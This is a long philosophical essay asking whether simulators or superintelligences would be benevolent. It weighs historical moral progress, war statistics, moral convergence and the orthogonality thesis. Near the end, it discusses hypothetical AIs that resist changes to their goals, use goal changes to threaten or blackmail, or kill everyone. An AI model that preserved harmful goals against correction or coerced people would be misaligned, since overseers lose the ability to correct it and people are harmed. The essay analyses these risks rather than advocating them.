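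In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) doubts that dystopias could endure, or that a superintelligence could persist if it were too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that made humans more benevolent. But those pressures come largely from other people, and a singleton by definition has no rivals strong enough to apply them. In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, Cannon (2013) calls the argument a "probabilistic generalization" and concedes that evil superintelligences may still arise, at least periodically. A bad simulator could harm us even if it did not last long, since switching off a simulation might take only a moment.

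Good defences would also let a civilisation survive without becoming kinder. If people could store copies of themselves in many places, a murderer would achieve little. Distance might help too. Baum and colleagues mention the suggestion that war between stars would be too hard to coordinate, because messages take years to arrive. A civilisation scattered over a thousand star systems could contain many vicious people and lose only a few systems to them. Cannon's evidence that attack outpaces defence comes from one species on one planet, where people live within range of one another's missiles. That evidence may apply better to the civilisations Smart predicts, which would crowd into one small place.

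Under deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. According to Lemarchand, the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals reached 25,000 megatons in the 1970s, although an estimated 400 megatons would have been enough to devastate an enemy who had struck first. All the shells and bombs of the Second World War came to about 3 megatons. Leaders on both sides had good reason not to attack, even if they cared nothing for the people on the other side.

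The best answer to this example is that deterrence may not work for long enough. With a 1% chance of catastrophic failure each year, a civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and roughly one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the annual risk below one in a million. The risk would also grow as more people had their own weapons, because any one of them might be mad, mistaken or willing to die.

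It is hard to see fear alone achieving that, so the survival argument is probably right that very old civilisations have found something more reliable. Compassion is one candidate. Others are disarmament, close surveillance and weapons that need many people's consent to fire, and selfish people could agree to those three for their own safety.

### Those who cannot retaliate

In all of these cases, the people who have to restrain themselves are dealing with others who could hurt them. Cannon has a point that extensive cooperation between such people is hard to tell apart from compassion. A neighbour who helps out of kindness may behave for years just like one who helps because he fears reprisals. The difference shows when they deal with someone who can't retaliate, such as the dead or, for simulators, the people they simulate.

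Cannon's own writing on power explains the danger. *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving* (Cannon, 2021) argues that we generally can't predict an intelligence's final goals from how intelligent it is, but that every intelligence needs resources. One that needs other people's help or permission to get them has to take those people into account, which makes it relatively trustworthy. One that can get them alone is relatively untrustworthy, because it may or may not harm others along the way. Simulators need neither help nor permission from the people they simulate, so by this reasoning we should not trust them, however well they get on with one another.

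In the same essay, Cannon responds to the criticism that people with limited power can still behave immorally. He argues that "morality is essentially cooperation", so whatever encourages cooperation also encourages morality. If he is right, morality seems to leave out anyone with nothing to offer. In *God & the Cosmic Host with Lincoln Cannon*, a Christian Transhumanist Association podcast episode, he also argues that you can't be "genuine friends with someone who's incapable of being your enemy". That would rule out friendship between us and any simulators, unless we have some power over them that we don't know about.

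Wójtowicz asks towards whom superhumanity would be compassionate, such as its own members, animals or artificial intelligences. He also wonders what compassion would mean among posthumans who no longer suffered. Cannon agrees that the word needs more elaboration and wants to define it by observable behaviour rather than by inaccessible emotions. In 2016 he defined it as the capacity to refrain from thwarting others' goals, or to assist with them. Taken literally, this definition makes compassion an ability, so a more powerful civilisation would have more of it even if it never used it. Version 4.0 still compares the compassion of civilisations without specifying who receives it.

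*New God Argument Challenges* (2010), by a critic who blogs as Vblogger, similarly objects that human societies are terrible at reserving power for the benevolent, and that nothing in Cannon's argument separates good motives from bad. *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument* (Cannon, 2010) replies that benevolence need not rise in everyone, only "on the whole and among the empowered", and that otherwise we will destroy ourselves. This is a fair answer to objections about individual villains. But the powerful can avoid destroying one another by being considerate to one another, and the reply gives them no comparable reason to be considerate to anyone else.

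Cannon addressed the problem of the powerless most directly in response to a talk by Joshua Fox. Fox argued, using human treatment of horses as an example, that selfishly motivated benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. Cannon answered that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests Fox's view was too narrow.

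The movement is good evidence that people can come to care about creatures that will never repay them, but it gives little support to the survival argument, because no civilisation has perished because it was cruel to horses. Our descendants would need some other reason to care about simulated people. They might be disposed to sympathise even with the weak, or they might reason that pain is bad whoever feels it. Lemarchand assumes something like this when he claims that civilisations which achieve harmony at home will extend it to all living beings, but he gives no mechanism that would force them to. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider selfish motives, lasting benevolent dispositions and an intrinsic concern for human welfare, and conclude that in highly intelligent AI systems, all three are either insufficient or unlikely to arise without deliberate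 design. Cannon completely agrees with Fox that nobody should assume a superintelligence will be benevolent.

Two earlier formulations of Cannon's argument addressed the relationship that matters here, the one between creators and the beings they create. According to one of the original three Charity Arguments, our creators probably treat us at least as well as they expect their own creators to treat them. Under version 3.0, posthumans would probably connect experientially with their creations, and so would be more compassionate towards us than we can imagine. A simulator who felt our pain would have a reason to spare us even without any threat of retaliation. Cannon calls version 3.0 experimental, and it depends on the simulators choosing to connect in this way. Version 4.0 replaces both formulations with a general claim about decentralised power.

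Cannon might say that a society whose members hold absolute power over simulated worlds hasn't really decentralised. On his account, decentralisation spreads power throughout a system by design, whereas fragmentation breaks it up among tribes but leaves it concentrated inside some of them. If the system includes the simulated people, his argument would protect them, because their simulators would need their cooperation. But the Decentralization Assumption would then mean that simulators probably share power with the people they simulate. That is much harder to believe than that they share it with one another, especially since, if we are simulated, our simulators don't seem to have offered us any.

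## Does history show that technology and moral progress go together?

The theories about complex networks and deadly weapons don't easily explain why anyone would be kind to people who can't retaliate. Human history offers more direct evidence, because it shows how people treated the weak while their own power grew enormously. Over the past three centuries, humans have invented steam engines, vaccines and computers. They have also outlawed slavery, stopped torturing suspected witches and given women the vote. Optimists think the two trends are connected and expect our descendants to continue in the same direction.

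### What counts as moral progress

Moral progress is improvement in how people treat others, or in their beliefs about how they should treat them. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that it comes in several kinds, which cannot all be reduced to one. A society might grant rights to a group it used to exclude, stop condemning harmless behaviour, or realise that a misfortune it used to blame on foreigners is nobody's fault.

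Nobody can measure all of that at once, so researchers use proxies. They count violent deaths, record when countries changed their laws, or ask people which beings deserve moral concern. Facal quotes a definition from Jacy Anthis and Eze Paez, under which a community's moral circle has expanded if it gives more consideration to beings who used to get less than full consideration. The proxies can conflict, for example if a country passes its first animal welfare law in the same decade that it builds its first factory farms.

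### The favourable evidence

Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) collects much of the evidence, relying on Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) for the long decline of violence. In small stateless societies, he reports, between 10% and 30% of people are killed by other people, and most of those killed are men who die in war. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for gossip and for stealing cabbages. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2011. Women's suffrage began to spread around 1920, and slavery is now illegal everywhere.

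Attitudes toward violence changed too. Alexander and Peter were both called "the Great" for their conquests, and as late as 1804 the sitting US vice president, Aaron Burr, killed former treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks.

The estimates for stateless societies are less reliable than some of the other figures because they come from only sixteen prehistoric sites and seven peoples whom anthropologists studied, a tiny sample of the human past. Much of the fall in murder came before the steam engine, so courts and policing probably contributed more to it than machines did.

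Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes this history as a widening of concern from family and tribe to nation, race and all humans. W. E. H. Lecky had already written in 1869 that benevolence embraces first the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. In a passage that Facal quotes, Singer says the circle can justifiably stop expanding only when it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. That would include conscious simulated people. But Singer was arguing about where concern ought to stop, and a society might stop sooner.

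Huemer thinks these changes fit together too well to be random, since they concern many separate issues, have run in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. He explains them by arguing that liberal values are objectively correct and that people gradually notice this. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for their dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence. In his account, a few people at any given time see slightly past the errors of their society, and they tend to have more influence than average. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism, and once people took his kind of toleration for granted, later reformers could extend it. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the same history makes better sense if there are no objective moral truths.

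We could benefit from our descendants' kindness whichever explanation of moral progress is right, but the explanation affects how far the trend is likely to extend. If humans have been discovering moral truths, other species might discover them too, whereas a cause specific to human societies might not operate anywhere else.

### Why security might make people kinder

Buchanan and Powell propose a cause of the second kind. They start from the water flea. Some species grow helmets and spines, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. This armour takes energy and slows the flea down, so growing it is useful only when the flea needs protection.

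Buchanan and Powell think that human hostility to outsiders works similarly. Our ancestors faced raids, scarce food and unfamiliar diseases, so distrust of strangers often saved their lives. But it also lost them trade, allies and marriage partners. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who could adjust their attitudes to their circumstances. People who grow up surrounded by signs of danger become suspicious of other groups, and people who grow up safe can learn to include them. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to spread and last only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they see no uniform tendency towards progress.

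Several kinds of evidence support this. Xenophobia tends to be stronger where infectious disease is common, and it rises during severe economic downturns. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, raid and kill their neighbours, while bonobos, who have plenty, live relatively peacefully.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues found something similar in experiments with money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets made fairer offers. They were also more generous in a version where the stranger had no power to refuse.

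Surveys support the same conclusion. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, to study the effects of being able to take survival for granted, which he called existential security. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), he reported that people who grew up feeling this secure were on average more tolerant of foreigners and gay people and more supportive of equality for women. He argued that people mostly keep the values they formed when young, so a society becomes more liberal slowly, as secure generations replace insecure ones. However, the survey questions are mainly about fellow humans, many of whom could be a respondent's neighbours or colleagues.

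Huemer considers a similar hypothesis, that our genes incline us towards liberal beliefs when we are well off and secure, and rejects it for two reasons. First, he doesn't see how such genes would have helped anyone reproduce, which Buchanan and Powell answer with their point about trade and alliances. Second, he observes that the aristocrats of the past were wealthy and secure but illiberal, and oppressed everyone else. This objection is harder to answer, and it is worrying because simulators would also be rich, safe and in charge of people with far less power.

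Buchanan and Powell can reply that security is necessary for inclusive morality but not sufficient. People also need reasons to cooperate with strangers and ways to understand other people's perspectives. Attitudes can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Herders from lawless regions brought a culture of honour to the American South, and it faded slowly after people no longer needed it. A civilisation that became immensely powerful within a generation or two might likewise keep its old prejudices.

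The theory therefore predicts that a civilisation of great abundance could develop a very wide moral circle, since nobody in it need go hungry or fear infection, and it might have no enemies. Whether it did would depend on its institutions and culture, and on whether the abundance reached individuals. If digital people copied themselves until each had barely enough computing power to survive, their civilisation could be highly productive while its members were poor, anxious and competing with one another.

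### Has war declined?

The most disputed part of Pinker's case is about war. No war since 1945 has killed as many people as either world war did, and many writers call this period the Long Peace.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, deny that the history of war shows a trend, finding no visible change in the number of conflicts over the past 500 years. Very large wars are rare, so long gaps between them are normal. If wars on the scale of the Second World War broke out at random, once a century on average, the chance of 80 years without one would be about 45%. At half that rate, the chance would be about 67%. Eighty years without such a war therefore favour the lower rate by only about three to two.

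Past wars can also be a poor guide to how deadly war is on average. Among large wars, the probability that a war kills more than x people is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where statisticians estimate α from the data. If α is below 1, doubling x cuts the probability by less than half, so wars in each larger size range add more to the expected death toll than those in the range below. The average then depends mostly on enormous wars, few or none of which have happened yet. Cirillo says in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, that estimates of α for war casualties are often below 1. The mathematical average is infinite in that case. Real wars can't kill more people than exist, but a historical record without the worst cases will still tend to make war look safer than it is.

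Cirillo and Taleb also distrust some of the old death tolls that make the present look peaceful. Scholars long used tax censuses to estimate how much a rebellion had reduced China's population, but the counts may have fallen because the rebellion left fewer officials to take them.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline in how readily states start conflicts, apart from a drop after the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began.

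In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says he was surprised that Taleb objected, because he thought they agreed. He devotes 21 pages of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* to historians who read too much into trends in war, and another dozen to how the sizes of wars vary. He never claimed that another world war was impossible. The economist Michael Spagat says that much of the book would hold up even if its thesis about war were wrong. Murders and executions are numerous and mostly separate events, so statisticians can measure their decline without worrying that one enormous case will overturn the result.

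The critics are right that the evidence for a lasting decline in great wars is weak, but this doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same. Unfortunately, ending a simulation would be more like a great war than a murder, because it might happen only once, after a long quiet period, and kill everyone in the simulation.

### The latest figures

Recent data on organised violence do not show steady improvement. Such violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), and only one other year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 had a higher death toll. States took part in 65 armed conflicts, the most since records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold from the previous year, to about 76,500, mainly because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher.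 *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same programme but puts the total number of deaths above 255,000. The 61 conflicts in 2024 were already a record, which Rustad called a "structural shift", according to ReliefWeb.

Even so, 244,600 deaths is only about 0.4% of all deaths worldwide that year. Adding ordinary murders brings the share to roughly 1%, still far below the 10% to 30% that Huemer gives for stateless societies.

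Democracy has lost more of its recent gains. Huemer wrote in 2016 that it appeared "poised to take over the globe". *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, compared with 50% in 2005. The previous year's edition gave 72%, according to Democracy Without Borders. Governments are also using torture more against their political opponents, and the problem is getting substantially worse in 33 countries.

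How far democracy has fallen depends on how countries are weighted. The world is back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population. Weighted by economic output, democracy has fallen 36% from its peak in 2000, and since 2019 it has been at its lowest level in over 50 years. The decline in this last measure weakens the case that wealth brings better government, because China grew rich without becoming democratic and the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy while remaining very rich. More encouragingly, 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed.

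The reversal has not taken the world back to 1800, but it happened within a single working life and reached some of the richest and most secure societies that have ever existed. Buchanan and Powell's explanation is that people turn against outsiders when they believe they are in danger, even if they are not. Leaders who benefit from hostility can therefore create it with propaganda. Nazi Germany was among the most technologically advanced countries of its day, yet its schoolteachers had a manual with instructions to teach pupils the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Buchanan and Powell see such propaganda as indirect evidence of moral progress, since nobody would need to call people vermin if everyone were already willing to kill humans. A simulator who wanted to delete us could similarly excuse it on the grounds that we are only simulated.

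Including false beliefs makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. Researchers could attribute a rich country's tolerance to security and its intolerance to people feeling threatened, so the theory would fit either outcome. To test it, they would have to measure how threatened people feel before their politics change.

### What stronger societies did to weaker ones

To judge how simulators would treat us, it is better to look at what happened when one society was much better armed than another, since peace between equals is weak evidence.

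In 1835, Māori groups with muskets invaded the Chatham Islands, whose Moriori inhabitants had a tradition of not fighting to the death. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved most of the others. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed around 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 of its own men. Parliament had voted 65 years earlier to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, so a society can make great moral progress on one issue and still massacre its opponents.

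New technology could also make an existing evil worse. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made it much cheaper to separate cotton fibre from the seeds. American planters then wanted more land and more workers, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

Huemer regards the end of the colonial empires as evidence on the other side. He thinks Britain could have kept its empire but gave it up because the British had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors. Genghis Khan, he says, would probably have executed someone like Gandhi. He has a point, but Britain was also deeply in debt after 1945, and it fought a brutal campaign in Kenya before it left. Conscience seems to have been most effective when ruling other people had also become expensive, and ruling a simulation might never become expensive in that way.

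The farmed pigs that one of Smart's readers mentioned are a closer parallel, because people bring them into existence for a purpose and kill them once it is served. Humans now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, up from about 8 billion in 1961, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The number killed per person roughly quadrupled over that period. Estimates for farmed fish range from about 80 billion to 170 billion a year.

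Buchanan and Powell find progress on animal welfare especially encouraging because the people who pushed for it were not themselves the victims. Campaigners used films of factory farms much as abolitionists had used drawings of slave ships, and many countries passed laws against cruelty. But the economic growth that made people more sympathetic to animals also let far more people buy meat, and technology made it possible to raise chickens indoors by the tens of thousands, so people killed many more animals.

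People kill animals to eat them, whereas a simulator might gain very little by ending us. But our safety would then depend on the simulators having no use for our deaths, and the history of farming suggests that moral progress alone would not protect us if they did.

### Might slavery have survived?

Even a real trend might owe a good deal to luck. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it quite possible that slavery would not have ended if history had gone somewhat differently. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who emphasises how much depended on the particular people who organised the British abolition campaign, many of them Quakers. Slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it, and the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. Industrialisation did not make forced labour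 obsolete either, since Nazi Germany later imposed it on more than ten million people.

Huemer argues that coincidence is a poor explanation for the worldwide abolition of slavery. Abraham Lincoln freed slaves partly to help win a war, but that can't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Huemer charts abolition in 49 of them and doubts that a separate chain of events happened to lead to the same result each time.

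The 49 did not all decide independently, so luck is a more plausible explanation than it would be if they had. Britain used its navy and its treaties to push other states out of the slave trade, and colonial powers made the law for much of the world, so one success in London could have caused many of the later ones. The reforms that followed were also connected to abolition. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who helped organise the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848, had met at an anti-slavery convention in London in 1840. Some of the coherence that impresses Huemer exists because reformers learned from one another.

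The best evidence that abolition wasn't just luck comes from places that acted before Britain. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777. Enslaved people in the French colony that became Haiti revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. So the British campaigners were not the world's only chance to end slavery. But Napoleon restored French colonial slavery in 1802, which shows that early successes could be reversed.

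Buchanan and Powell's account of the British abolition campaign suggests that its success depended on both favourable conditions and luck. The abolitionists arranged speaking tours for freed slaves, sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw what they saw, and supplied the clergy with ready-made sermons. To succeed, they needed printing presses, a literate public, freedom of expression and a government that responded to opinion. Britain had all of these by the late eighteenth century, so a campaign was likely to follow eventually, but it still needed people willing to run it for decades. Abolition was therefore not inevitable, though it was probably much more than a fluke.

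Simulated people would find it hard to repeat this success. They couldn't revolt as the Haitians did. They could speak for themselves, since a simulator could read everything we write, but that would help only if someone outside the simulation wanted to listen.

### From one species to all advanced civilisations

Facal extends the human trend to any civilisation that cooperates well enough to build simulations, but humanity is a sample of one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of how often an event occurs, one success raises the probability of the next from 1/2 to 2/3. So even if humanity had improved morally throughout its history, this would justify only modest confidence that an unrelated species would do the same.

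The mechanism may not transfer to other kinds of minds either. If Buchanan and Powell are right, security makes humans kinder because we evolved minds that adjust to danger. A species that never gained anything by cooperating with outsiders might lack this response, and artificial successors would have it only if someone built it in or it arose in some other way.

Human history is more relevant to our own descendants than to aliens. But the best evidence covers a few centuries, and those descendants might live thousands or millions of years from now, with minds they had redesigned. The favourable evidence also comes mostly from how societies treat humans who can work, vote, trade or rebel. It moderately supports the claim that rich, secure and open societies treat such people better. The evidence that these societies will spare beings wholly in their power is much weaker, because the record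 on such beings includes both the animal welfare movement and the slaughter of 80 billion animals a year.

Another worry is that we judge the past by our own values. If moral values drifted at random, people in any century would still find that recent generations agreed with them more than distant ones did, and they would see history as progress towards their own views. Huemer replies that random drift would not produce such coherent changes in one direction, for so long and in so many countries. This reply has some force, but European empires helped to spread the new values, so the countries that adopted them were hardly independent cases.

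Some measures of moral progress depend less on modern opinion. People have objected to their own torture and murder in every century, so a fall in either counts as progress by nearly any standard. Democracy and individual liberty are more open to dispute, and the treatment of animals might matter more than any other measure to descendants who cared about chickens as much as we care about children. Those descendants would also judge themselves by their own values, so they could switch us off and still see their history as moral progress.

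## Do greater intelligence and longer reflection lead to better values?

Descendants who deleted us and still believed they had made moral progress might be mistaken. If some values are correct in the way that some answers in arithmetic are, beings far more intelligent than us should be better at working them out, and they might have millions of years to do it. The thesis of moral convergence holds that different agents who learn and reflect enough would arrive at the same, correct values, even if some had evolved from something like a squid. If that is right, the optimistic view no longer depends on the record of one species.

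The usual argument for it has three steps:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Better reasoners are more likely to find them.
3. Those who find them want to act on them.

The argument needs every step. If there are no moral truths, intelligent beings have none to discover and would agree only if something else led them to. If moral truths exist but reasoning can't reach them, a superintelligence can't reason its way to them any more than we can. And beings who found the truth but didn't care about it might delete us knowing that it was wrong, as a burglar can steal knowing that theft is wrong.

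### Are there moral truths?

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. One reason to agree is that some preferences seem mistaken even when the person has all the facts. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. If his preference is irrational, what we should care about doesn't depend entirely on what we do care about. A realist can add that ignoring a pain because it belongs to somebody else is no better than ignoring it because it falls on a Tuesday.

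Antirealists can explain our moral convictions without appealing to moral truths. Natural selection favoured ancestors who loved their children and punished cheats, and it would have done so whether or not those attitudes were correct. Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would presumably be as sure of this as we are that such killing is wrong.

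Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. It makes our feeling of certainty poor evidence for moral truths, though it doesn't prove that there are none. Realists answer that evolution didn't select us for calculus either, and we still get it right. That is true, but an engineer's mistake in calculus may be exposed when a bridge falls down, and we have no comparable way to discover that a moral theory is wrong.

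Debunking arguments also cast doubt on the claim that better reasoners would find the truth. Someone who reasons from distorted intuitions may only make them more consistent. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply such arguments to the problem of giving AI systems good values. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral theories share decisions, so an error in one should do less damage.

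### Would better reasoners agree?

Greater intelligence would settle some disputes. Two people may disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different results from legalising it, and better forecasts would help them. The remaining disputes may be too hard for humans to resolve. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all.

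William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse quote that comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will converge on good values. They set a demanding standard for convergence: most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want the good as such, whatever it turned out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else mattered more does not meet this standard.

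MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect reflection to lead people to the same values, even with superintelligent advisers. People already agree about a great deal, such as the value of health and wealth, but those are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience matters, and someone who thinks getting what you want is what matters can both value a hospital. But with unlimited technology, the hedonist's ideal life might become a uniform bliss in which nobody wants much, and the other person might see little value in it.

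People also agree partly because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If beings no longer needed their neighbours' approval, their values might gradually diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

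Different minds would come to share the same values through reflection if something led them all toward those values. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that experience itself could do this, if having a good experience inclines you to believe that it is good. In that case, aliens and artificial minds might converge with us too.

If nothing of the kind exists, even people who start with similar values face too many open questions to answer them all the same way. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain should have them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt the popular idea that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think it more likely that either hardly anyone converges or a wide range of beings do.

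However, the optimistic view can survive a lot of disagreement. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series to which the essay belongs, is about how to get a future nearly as good as possible, and only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Sparing us is much easier to achieve. Two civilisations could disagree about what to do with a galaxy and both refuse to kill the inhabitants of a simulation, just as the hedonist and the other patient agreed about the hospital. But partial agreement might not protect us, because utilitarians of every kind might conclude that the computer running our world should run happier people instead.

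### Would they act on what they found?

David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On a related question, internalists hold that if you sincerely judge something to be wrong, you must have at least some motivation to avoid it. They point out how odd it would be for someone to say that torture is wrong and then add that this gave them no reluctance to do it. Externalists think such people are possible, and that some psychopaths and some people with severe depression may be real examples.

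MacAskill and Moorhouse think that neither externalism nor internalism guarantees good behaviour. If externalists are right, a society could learn the moral truth and carry on as before, as many of us do after deciding that we ought to give more to charity. If internalists are right, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the moral truth, and may, for example, avoid lectures about charity because they suspect the lecturer is right.

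People also don't generally want to be the person they would become after endless reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that a million years of thought would convince you that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's. You would probably still buy the present. Superintelligent advisers might not change this, because people may choose advisers the way politicians do, to help them act on views they already hold.

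The Forethought essay points out that billionaires together own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They give this little even though wealth might make it easier to act well, since people can usefully spend only so much on themselves. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want twice as many galaxies for the same reason that a collector wants twice as many stamps.

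David Pearce has explored a more direct connection between knowledge and kindness. A mind that understood everything would have to understand what other minds feel, and it is hard to imagine fully grasping someone's agony without wanting it to stop. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (Pearce, 2019), he grants that the idea of a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is not obviously incoherent at first glance. The connection is plausible for a being that literally feels the pain it studies, but much less so for one that only predicts how people in pain behave, since a competent torturer also needs that skill.

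Even if Pearce is right about the connection, it may not protect us. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to keep walking the Earth. It might change us into something gentler, which would be kinder than killing us, but some of us would see little difference between the two. So all three steps of the argument could be true, and advanced beings could agree perfectly about what is good, without valuing our survival.

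### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

*The Superintelligent Will* also contains the best-known argument against relying on intelligence to produce good values. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His examples include an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

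Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Much of his argument depends on this definition. Parfit's man could be a brilliant planner and use that skill to schedule all his painful dental appointments on Tuesdays. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational, because the man could clearly be intelligent in this sense either way.

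The thesis is also compatible with moral realism, even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could be superb at getting what it wants but lack whatever ability is needed to understand those truths, or it could understand them but have a stronger desire for something else. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, mostly minor. For example, a very simple mind can't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent being that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

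If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can infer that simulators are kind just from their ability to build a world. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, whereas the optimistic view is about which are likely. The thesis could be true even if every advanced civilisation in the universe were good.

To estimate an agent's likely goals, we need to know where they came from. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent, although copying or enhancing the brain could corrupt them. The thesis is therefore less worrying if our simulators grew out of a humanity like ours than if they are machines designed from scratch. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further than Bostrom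 about machines built with present methods. It warns that in practice they can end up with a huge variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape, and that the danger is indifference rather than malice.

A being that starts with bad goals also has a reason to keep them. If you love your children, you will probably refuse a pill that would make you happier by making you stop caring about them, because you want them looked after. Similarly, an AI that wanted paperclips would resist becoming an AI that wanted justice, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers the view that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so that a superintelligence would have to be good at both. He replies that even a system with a great capacity for moral judgement would usually keep harmful final goals once it had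 them. He also gives tentative reasons to think this would apply to a superintelligence made with something like today's training methods.

There are exceptions here too. Bostrom mentions an agent that has the goal of becoming more compassionate, as quite a few humans do. He adds that an agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, arguing that an AI's goals would then depend partly on its intelligence. However, the changes they describe would help an AI threaten and blackmail as well as cooperate. The AI would also be responding to agents with something to offer, and people in a simulation have nothing that their simulators couldn't take.

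### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning about superintelligence, but in the late 1990s he wanted to build one as soon as possible. He thought he had nothing to lose. If moral value exists, he reasoned, a superintelligence would probably discover it, and if it doesn't, a world in which an AI had killed everyone would be no worse than the present one.

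This reasoning leaves out the possibility that our values matter enormously to us but not every intelligent mind would discover or care about them. An AI that killed everyone would then be a disaster by any standard we accept, and making it more intelligent would only make it better at killing.

Yudkowsky gave up his view slowly. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how, in 2001, he admitted a growing chance that he was wrong while finding new justifications for the same plan. He finally changed his mind because of the general idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is one such process, and without any thought it produced eyes and wings, but also wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. If an AI is another, it may steer the world very effectively towards an outcome whether or not that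 outcome is worth having.

He has also made the point with old science fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed monster sometimes carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably thought of her as simply attractive, and didn't consider whether a giant insect would find her so. Someone who expects every intelligent alien to be drawn to kindness may be making the same mistake.

A realist could reply that pain is different, because what makes it bad might lie in the pain and not in the observer. The comparison with natural selection is also limited, because natural selection can't think about morality. Its cruelty shows that a process can be very good at design without any morals, but it is weak evidence about beings who can think about morality and have a long time to do so. Yudkowsky's old argument still fails, because he proposed risking everyone's life on the hope that such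 beings would come to care.

### Could they grow into it?

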